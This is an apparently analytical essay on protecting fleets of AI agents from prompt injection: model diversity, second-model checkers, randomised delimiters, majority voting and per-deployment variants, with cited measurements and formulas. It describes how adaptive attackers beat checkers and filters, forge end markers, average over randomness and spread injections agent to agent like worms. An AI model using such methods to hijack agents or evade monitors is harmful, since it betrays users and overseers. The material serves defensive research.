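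Keeping secret which model handles each task doesn't help much. If each email goes to a randomly chosen model, a text that works only on Gemini reaches Gemini half the time. An attacker who sends four such emails has about a 94% chance of reaching it at least once.

A company can do better by assigning models according to how much harm each agent could cause. If only 100 of the 1,000 agents can make payments, the company could run those on its strongest model and use a cheaper one for the rest. An attack would then hijack an average of 0.5 payment agents, compared with 4.5 if the company assigned models at random. This works only if the cheaper agents can't instruct the payment agents. Otherwise, an attacker can hijack a weak agent and use it to instruct a strong one, which is the trust attack that the Air Force workshop described.

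Models with different product names can also share weaknesses, particularly if one has learned from another's outputs. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three groups of programs that recognise handwritten digits. In the least varied group, the programs differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In the next, they also differed in training data and methods, and in the most varied group they differed in design as well. When attackers could make only very small changes to an image, they needed substantially more distinct attacks to break the most varied group. Variety may not explain the whole difference, because some of the designs in that group may have been harder to attack on their own. Still, the result suggests that a company should look for models with different designs and training, then test them on the same attacks.

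### Requiring a second model's approval

In a cross-checked fleet, one model proposes an action and another has to approve it before the software carries it out. The attack succeeds only if both models fail, which happens with probability

P(both fail) = p × t

Here p is the first model's failure rate, and t is the share of successful attacks on the first model that also get past the checker. The table shows the effect for 1,000 agents whose model fails on 2% of attacks.

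| Checker | t | Chance that an attack succeeds | Average number of harmful actions per attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 2% | 20 |
| Independent model, also failing on 2% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.4 |
| Another copy of the same model | 50% | 1% | 10 |
| Different model with high transfer | 60% | 1.2% | 12 |

An independent checker would stop 98% of successful attacks, while a different model to which attacks transfer at a high rate would stop 40%. Another copy of the same model would stop 50%, a figure that comes from Gray Swan's reruns. If these rates applied to checkers, a different model could be no better than a second copy.

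The measured transfer rates may not apply to a checker, because Gray Swan measured whether a text hijacked a second model doing the same job as the first. A checker has a different job and its own instructions, and it can stop the attack by refusing. A text that makes an agent send a file to a stranger won't necessarily make a checker approve sending it. So t may be lower than the measured rates, even if the checker is a copy of the same model.

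Unlike dividing tasks, cross-checking can't make a successful attack more likely, as long as the checker has no power to act and nobody removes other safeguards because of it. An attack has to get past both models, which can't happen more often than getting past the stronger one. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did the work and Opus 4.5 checked it, with the rates and the 60% transfer used above, attacks would succeed 0.3% of the time, down from 8.5% for Gemini alone. But Opus alone would bring the rate down to 0.5%, so most of the benefit would come from using a stronger model rather than from using two.

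The protection also depends on what the checker reads. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent tried to send a resignation letter. A checker could reject that action after seeing only the request and the letter. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoices in the inbox, the checker would have to read the invoices too, and an injection in one of them would reach both models.

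*The Model Knows Better* (2026) notes that when a team of medical agents discusses a patient's case, an injection in the patient's record reaches every agent at once, so none of them starts from clean information. The paper's defence checks whether the patient's findings support the clinical judgments in the record. It reduced the attacks' success rate to between 0.9% and 9.1% with the Qwen model and between 3.1% and 15.2% with Llama. This kind of check doesn't rely on the agents agreeing with each other, but an attacker who could also forge the findings might defeat it.

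Agreement can also mislead the people in charge. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when related models share a flaw, the result looks like corroboration, because every agent is confident and none raises an alarm. It advises companies to treat unanimous agreement in unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign, and to include checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or human review. If staff stop looking at payments because two models have approved them, the company may be less safe than it was with one model.

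Cross-checking also has everyday drawbacks. Every check requires another model run and makes the user wait, and checkers refuse some legitimate actions. If a checker wrongly refuses 1% of them, a task with 20 checked actions has an 18% chance of at least one false refusal. In a fleet that checks 50,000 actions a day, checkers would wrongly refuse 500, and staff would spend 25 hours a day reviewing them at three minutes each. Checking only the 2,500 actions that move money or send data outside the company would reduce the daily review time to 75 minutes.

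### Checkers against attackers who adapt

A prepared attacker can greatly reduce the benefit of a checker. If two independent models each fail on 2% of texts, an attacker trying texts at random needs an average of 50 attempts to beat one model and 2,500 to find a text that beats both. An attacker with private access to both models can instead build the text in stages, keeping a part that works on one model while searching for a part that works on the other. If the two parts don't interfere with each other, the search may take closer to 100 attempts than 2,500.

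Recent research supports having different models check each other. *PlanFlip* (2026) reports that a checker built on the same model as the planning agent misses plans that an injection has corrupted, and calls a mixture of models a prerequisite for security. The research gives less information about attackers who prepare for the checker. A different model might check better than a copy of the planner but still fail against an attacker who spends a long time searching for its weaknesses.

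A filter is a second model that must approve a text, so the attacks by Nasr and colleagues on four filters give some idea of how much a second model helps when the attacker adapts. PIGuard, the best of the four, completely stopped the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro but helped much less against an attacker that could revise its text. That attacker succeeded in 71% of scenarios, compared with 100% without a filter.

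These filters inspected incoming text, and the attacker could see their scores. A checker should be harder to beat if it reviews actions, reveals nothing to outsiders and reads as little untrusted content as possible. To confirm this, researchers would have to let attackers optimise against the agent and the checker together, and compare a checker that uses the agent's model with one that uses a different model.

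### Injections that spread from agent to agent

When agents read one another's messages, an injection can spread like a worm. A hijacked agent includes the injected text in its output, another agent reads it, and the process repeats. Security Boulevard's *Infectious Prompt Injection Attacks on Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes how this could happen and adds that the text may persist if an agent stores it in memory. The article relies on company engineers' opinions and gives no measurements.

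Whether such an injection keeps spreading depends on one number:

R = m × s

Here m is the number of other agents that each hijacked agent would hijack if every agent were susceptible, and s is the share of agents that run a susceptible model. If R is above 1, the number of new victims tends to grow each round. If R is below 1, it shrinks, and an outbreak that starts with one agent hijacks 1/(1 − R) agents on average before it dies out.

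Suppose each hijacked agent writes to ten others chosen at random, and the text hijacks copies of a susceptible model half the time. Then m is 5. The table shows what happens to 1,000 agents divided equally among models if the text works on only one model.

| Number of models | Susceptible share | R | Agents hijacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 5 | about 990, if the outbreak takes hold |
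| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | about 450, if it takes hold |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | borderline |
| 6 | 17% | 0.83 | about 6 on average |
| 10 | 10% | 0.5 | about 2 on average |

The figures for the two largest outbreaks come from a standard epidemic formula, z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where z is the share of susceptible agents that the outbreak eventually reaches. With two models, the attacker still captures nearly every agent that runs on the susceptible one. Adding a sixth model makes far more difference, because it takes the fleet below the epidemic threshold.

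Using six models won't achieve this if the same text works on several of them. Attacks that first beat Opus 4.5 also worked on other models between 44% and 81% of the time. In a fleet of ten models, a text with that transfer rate would work on five to eight of them on average, and R would be about 2.5 to 4. Mixing models helps more against texts that work only on weak models. In Gray Swan's reruns, none of the attacks that first beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If fewer than 20% of the agents ran Qwen and the rest ran Opus, R would stay below 1 for such texts.

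Limiting who can write to whom is usually cheaper than adding models. If each agent in the example could write to only one other agent, m would be 0.5, and the outbreak would die out even if every agent ran the same model. The restriction could interfere with the agents' work, but a company could apply it only to messages that contain text from strangers.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) found that injections passed from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time in its tests. At that rate, a hijacked agent would have to reach at least four others for R to exceed 1 in a fleet where every agent was susceptible. Defences outside the prompt reduced the overall success rate, across all types of injection, to 4.2%. If that figure also held for messages between agents, each hijacked agent would have to reach at least 24 others. Real outbreaks would probably need more contacts, because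 an injection can succeed without making the agent pass it on.

The susceptible share is measured across all agents that might receive the message, whichever company owns them. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, gave two reasons why viruses do more harm to common software than to rare software. Common software is a more attractive target, and a virus spreading to another computer is more likely to find it there. A company that chooses an unusual model may therefore protect its own agents, but it can do little to stop an outbreak elsewhere. If a million agents exchange messages and one company moves its 1,000 to a different model, the susceptible share falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

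## Whether randomising one model makes its copies fail differently

A company that wants to keep a single model can try to make its copies differ by changing each one at random, as Birman and Schneider recommended for ordinary software. An attack that depends on a detail of one copy then fails on most of the others. Several defences for language models are based on this idea.

### Hiding where a program keeps its code

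Many attacks on ordinary software make a program jump to code that the attacker wants it to run, so the attacker needs to know the code's address, or location in memory. Shmatikov's lecture slides *Address Space Layout Randomization* give the example of the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on every machine. Address space layout randomisation puts the parts of a program at unpredictable locations, so one address no longer works on every machine. A wrong guess usually crashes the program instead of giving the attacker control.

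Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, measured how long it takes to guess a randomised location. They attacked a web server on a 32-bit Linux computer, using a flaw they had added. The system placed the relevant code at random in one of 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible locations. Each wrong guess crashed one of the server's processes, but the server replaced it with another that had the same layout, so the attacker could try the locations in order. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

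A critic named Brad objected on the Dailydave security mailing list that this speed depended on ideal conditions, such as a server that allowed 150 simultaneous connections. Shacham and colleagues agree that the number of connections limited the speed, but say 150 was the default. A slower server would lengthen the attack without changing the number of guesses it needs.

With n random bits there are 2ⁿ possible layouts. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker never has to repeat a wrong guess, and the right one is equally likely to come at any point in the search. The expected number of guesses is

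(1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ + 1) / 2

If the layout stays fixed, an attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average to find 16 random bits. If the system chooses a new layout after every guess, past failures give the attacker no information. Each guess then has a 1 in 65,536 chance of success, so the attacker needs 65,536 guesses on average. Changing the layout therefore only doubles the attacker's work, as one extra random bit would. Using many more bits is far more effective. A 64-bit computer can randomise at least 40 bits, which would take about 115 years on average to guess at the speed of the 2004 attack.

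Changing the layout often is still useful if the attacker might learn it some other way, because the information soon goes out of date. Watching for crashes offers limited protection. If a monitor reacts only after ten crashes in a minute, an attacker can make nine guesses a minute and expect to succeed in about two and a half days. If the monitor shuts down the server after a crash, attackers can also easily take the website offline.

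Even with only 16 bits of randomisation, an attacker who sends the same guess to 1,000 machines with separately chosen layouts has about a 1.5% chance of capturing any of them. Without randomisation, the attacker captures all 1,000. The defence is this effective because the attack cannot work without the right address. Randomly changing a language model protects it in the same way only if the injection depends on something the attacker has to guess.

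### Random sampling and repeated attempts

Language models already have one source of randomness, the sampling of each token. An attacker can succeed without predicting the samples by finding a text that works often enough. When Gray Swan reran attacks that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model, they worked again at least half the time, so sampling protects some copies but far from all.

It also gives the attacker a reason to try again. If an injection succeeds on a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

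1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

An injection that works on 20% of runs has a 67% chance of succeeding within five tries, 89% within ten and 99% within 20.

Whether this randomness helps the defender depends on what the attacker can do. The table shows the average number of agents an attacker hijacks on two imaginary models, each running 1,000 agents. On the consistent model, 20% of injections work on every copy every time, and the rest never work. On the random model, every injection works on 20% of runs.

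| What the attacker sends to each agent | Consistent model | Random model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One untested text, once | 200 | 200 |
| One untested text, ten times | 200 | 893 |
| One text that worked in private tests, once | 1,000 | 200 |
| One text that worked in private tests, ten times | 1,000 | 893 |

The random model is much safer against an attacker who rehearses but gets only one chance, and much worse against one who can't rehearse but can repeat the same message. An attacker who can do both hijacks most of the fleet with or without randomisation. With randomisation, one untested text hijacks about 200 of the 1,000 agents every time, instead of hijacking all 1,000 one time in five and none otherwise.

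The defender can make repeated attempts riskier by watching for failures. If each failed attempt has a probability d of getting the attacker blocked, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds against a given agent is

q / (q + (1 − q)d)

With q and d both at 20%, this is about 56%. With no monitoring it would approach 100%.

Real attackers can also change the text between attempts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an attacker that learned from each reply extracted every secret given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It had extracted all the secrets from Gemini and GPT-5.4 within ten rounds. Sampling alone is therefore a weak defence when the attacker can keep talking to the agent.

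### Markers that change with every request

A developer can add randomness by varying how the agent's instructions separate trusted from untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes marking untrusted text by putting a special marker before and after it, or by inserting a special character between all its words. The system prompt then tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. If the marker is always the same, an attacker who learns it can write a false end marker to make the instructions that follow seem to come from outside the untrusted section.

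Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, made the markers unpredictable. For each request, their software picks a pair at random from a list. They assume that the attacker may know the whole list but not which pair the software has picked. If there are n pairs, and a correct guess always succeeds, the chance of a successful attack is

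P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × b

Here b is the chance that the attack succeeds when the guess is wrong. With 100 pairs and b at 5%, P is 5.95%. With 1,000 pairs it is 5.1%, and with an unlimited number it is 5%. A longer list makes a correct guess less likely but has almost no effect on attacks that don't need the marker.

A false end marker depends on the secret, just as an attack on memory depends on an address, but a persuasive instruction does not. In Lambda's contest, a false claim that someone had already approved a request worked on agents with quite different instructions, and such a claim doesn't refer to a marker. If 1,000 agents each choose at random from 100 pairs of markers, a text that depends on one pair will hijack about ten of them, while a text that works on the model half the time, whatever the marker, will hijack about 500.

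Wang and colleagues tested their defence with 1,200 attack texts, running each five times on every model. The agent's job was to summarise the user's input, so the attacker was the user. Attacks succeeded on 1.83% of runs with GPT-3.5, 1.92% with GPT-4, 4.28% with DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% with Llama 3.3. Two kinds of attack that don't need the marker succeeded more often on Llama, at 33.4% for texts that asked the model to play a role and 25.2% for texts that told it to disregard its instructions.

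When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same list of markers with five different versions of the instruction explaining them, the success rate ranged from 21% to 95%. Long markers with labels such as "BEGIN" worked better than short ones. The low overall rates may therefore be due more to clear markers and instructions than to randomness.

Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, replaced the list with a new marker for every request, which an outsider has almost no chance of guessing. The table compares the two methods on one attack text with disguised spelling and a claim of urgency, with 100 attempts in each case.

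| Model | Markers from a list | New marker every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 38% |

The improvement on Llama is too large to be chance, but the one on DeepSeek could easily be chance. Secrecy also may not have caused the improvement. Dorzhiev and Liu used fixed attack texts taken or adapted from earlier papers, so none of them could exploit a marker that had leaked in an earlier reply. Llama may have improved because the new markers, which looked different from the old ones, were clearer. On both models the attack still succeeded 38% of the time against a marker that nobody could guess, which suggests that b can be large.

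Another text contained an instruction to repeat the markers, and the model always followed it. The leak was of no further use because the software had already chosen a different marker for the next request. Like frequent changes to a program's memory layout, new markers mainly limit the damage from a leak.

Wang and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. The closest evidence comes from defences that hide other secrets. One, Data Sentinel, checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading suspicious text. Nasr and colleagues got past it by redefining the model's task instead of attacking the secret.

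### Choosing the text that works best on average

Image recognition researchers had met the same problem years earlier. An attacker who wants a program to misread a picture can calculate the gradient, which shows how small changes to the picture affect the program's error and which change would increase it most. Some defences randomly altered the image or the program, so the gradient differed on every run and seemed useless.

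Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that seven defences at that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, relied on making the gradient hard to use, and that randomness was one of three ways of doing this. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) explains that an attacker can calculate the gradient many times and use the average. The random differences largely cancel out, leaving a direction that works against the defence as a whole. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues add in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that noise-based defences often get much of their apparent strength from disrupting the attacker's search, which leaves the weakness itself in place.

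Averaging doesn't defeat every random defence. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) reports that averaging made no difference to the result when tested against random changes to images. It also wouldn't help an attacker against 40 random bits of memory layout, because no single address works on more than a tiny fraction of machines.

The same approach works with text, even if the attacker has no gradient. Let s(x, r) be the chance that text x succeeds when the random choices are r. An attacker who has to write the text before the defender makes those choices looks for the x with the highest average:

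average success of x ≈ (s(x, r₁) + s(x, r₂) + … + s(x, rₘ)) / m

If one text always works with a particular marker out of 100 and never with the others, while a second works 40% of the time with any marker, their average success rates are 1% and 40%. An attacker who tests each a few dozen times will almost certainly choose the second. Testing against a randomised defence therefore leads attackers to choose persuasive texts over ones that depend on the secret marker.

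Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) used this principle at Google DeepMind in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They used automated attacks to try to make an agent pass on private information, such as a passport number. Each candidate text was tested on a random batch of 25 to 50 conversations, so that it would not depend on the details of one. The researchers then tried the best text from each attack method on 500 new conversations. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defence, the best method's texts made the agent pass on the passport number in at least 99.8% of these conversations, whether it was handling email or a calendar. The differences between conversations gave these agents practically no protection.

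Shi and colleagues also let the attackers adapt to several defences on the calendar task. One defence inserted a special token throughout the untrusted text, as in spotlighting, and another used a second model to paraphrase the text before the agent read it. The table shows how often the best text from each attack method succeeded.

| Attack method | What it writes | Inserted tokens | Paraphrasing |
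| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor Critic | Ordinary language | 82.4% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | A request followed by meaningless tokens | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| TAP | Ordinary language | 82.2% | 95.2% |

The inserted token was the same every time, so only paraphrasing tests a change that the attacker can't predict exactly. Paraphrasing nearly stopped Beam Search, probably because it drops meaningless tokens. But a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning, and TAP found an instruction that still worked in 95.2% of conversations after another model paraphrased it.

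The lower rates don't prove that paraphrasing stops those kinds of attack. In eight of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method, texts prepared without the defence worked better than texts prepared against it. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made successful attacks harder to find without removing the weakness, as the random image defences had done.

### Random rewording and majority votes

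*SmoothLLM* (2023) was designed to defend against jailbreaks by combining random changes with a vote. The software makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a certain percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. Another program judges whether each reply breaks the rules, and the user receives a reply that agrees with the majority. An attacker can know all of this except which characters will change.

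The method's guarantee rests on an assumption, set out in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's text have changed. That is plausible for a string of apparently random characters, but much less so for an ordinary sentence, which people and models can usually read despite a few typing errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) reports that changing characters worked well against meaningless strings and moderately well against attacks in ordinary language, but made the model worse at its normal work.

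Random changes can even improve an injection. Shi and colleagues started with one that succeeded in 4% of the conversations set aside for checking. They made small random changes to it over 100 rounds, keeping the best version each time, and the success rate rose to 32%. A defence that randomly alters untrusted text will presumably also strengthen an injection occasionally.

Voting also has a side effect that matters for a fleet. The table assumes nine altered copies, each of which fails independently.

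| Chance that one altered copy fails | Chance that most of the nine fail |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

The vote makes an attack less successful if it would hijack fewer than half of the agents without a vote, and more successful if it would hijack more than half. A text that would hijack 700 of 1,000 agents without a vote hijacks about 900 with one. Eckhardt and Lee found the same problem with inputs that defeat more than half of all versions of a program. The vote removes most of the variation that the random changes introduced, so agents again tend to fail together or not at all. An attacker who can test privately needs only to find a text that would hijack more than half of the agents without a vote.

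### A different variant for each deployment

A provider could go further and give each customer a model with slightly different weights, by randomising the data used in additional training or the order of that data. An attacker couldn't copy a customer's variant exactly, so they would have to build an injection on a similar one and hope it also worked on the customer's.

There is little evidence on whether randomising a model makes its copies fail differently. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) discusses JATMO, a method that trains a separate model for each task. In early tests, injections succeeded much less often against these models than against general ones, but the attacks were simple. JATMO also protects a model mostly by making it less able to do anything outside its task, rather than by making two models with the same job fail on different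 texts. The paper also mentions "moving target" defences, which periodically change a model's parameters or the software it runs in. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant measurement, which is how often injections built on some variants of a model work on others.

Google's retraining of Gemini gives a rough idea of how much protection a variant might offer. Shi and colleagues took injections that had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and ran them on Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist such attacks. The injections succeeded only 18% of the time. But when the attackers could practise on Gemini 2.5 itself, their best injection for the calendar task succeeded in 94.6% of conversations.

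Customers' variants might do better than Gemini 2.5 in one respect, because an outsider could not practise on them. They would probably do worse in another, because they would share most of their training and differ for arbitrary reasons, whereas Gemini 2.5 was a more capable model that Google had deliberately trained against these attacks. In the digit-recognition experiments by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, programs that differed only in their random starting numbers were easier to break as a group than programs that also differed in data, methods and design.

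The attacker's budget also matters. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found that when the attacker had the weights, existing attacks could get past defences based on additional training just by running for longer. The paper therefore calls for tests to show how the success rate changes as the budget grows. A low transfer rate after a short search on one variant wouldn't show that a longer search on many variants would also fail.

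Separate variants would also be harder to repair. A provider with 1,000 variants would have to retrain and test each one instead of a single model, and some might turn out weaker than the original. If the provider lets customers choose when to update, the weakest variants may stay in use the longest.

### Noise and real differences in judgment

The retry formula shows how random variation differs from a difference in knowledge. Suppose a message fools half of 1,000 targets the first time. If the other half have knowledge that exposes the trick, sending the message nine more times leaves those 500 safe. If each target instead has an independent 50% chance of being fooled each time, only about one will be safe after ten messages (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.98).

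Some differences between people clearly last. Bradley and Simms refused the restaurant caller because they thought his demand was wrong, and another call with the same script would probably not have changed their minds. Some employees at UC San Diego Health were also consistently harder to fool than others.

But most of the variation in the hospital's results came from neither the lure nor any lasting difference between employees, so the results don't support a sharp contrast between thoughtful humans and random machines. Part of the variation was probably luck, but part may have been what employees happened to know that day. For example, an employee who had just discussed vacation dates with a manager would have had a good reason to doubt a message about a new vacation policy. Sampling can't give an agent a reason like that, because a different random draw adds no information about whether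 the message is true. A company could partly make up for this by giving agents facts to check messages against, such as a list of approved suppliers, though an injection might still make an agent ignore them.

Random variation can still make it more likely that some copy reports an attack. If an injection works on every copy, no copy reports it. If it works on 80% of 1,000 agents, 200 resist, and if each of those has a 2% chance of reporting the message, the company receives at least one report about 98% of the time. A report only helps if software collects it and can stop the other agents before they act. If all 1,000 agents read the same email within a minute, the report may arrive after the 800 vulnerable agents have already acted.
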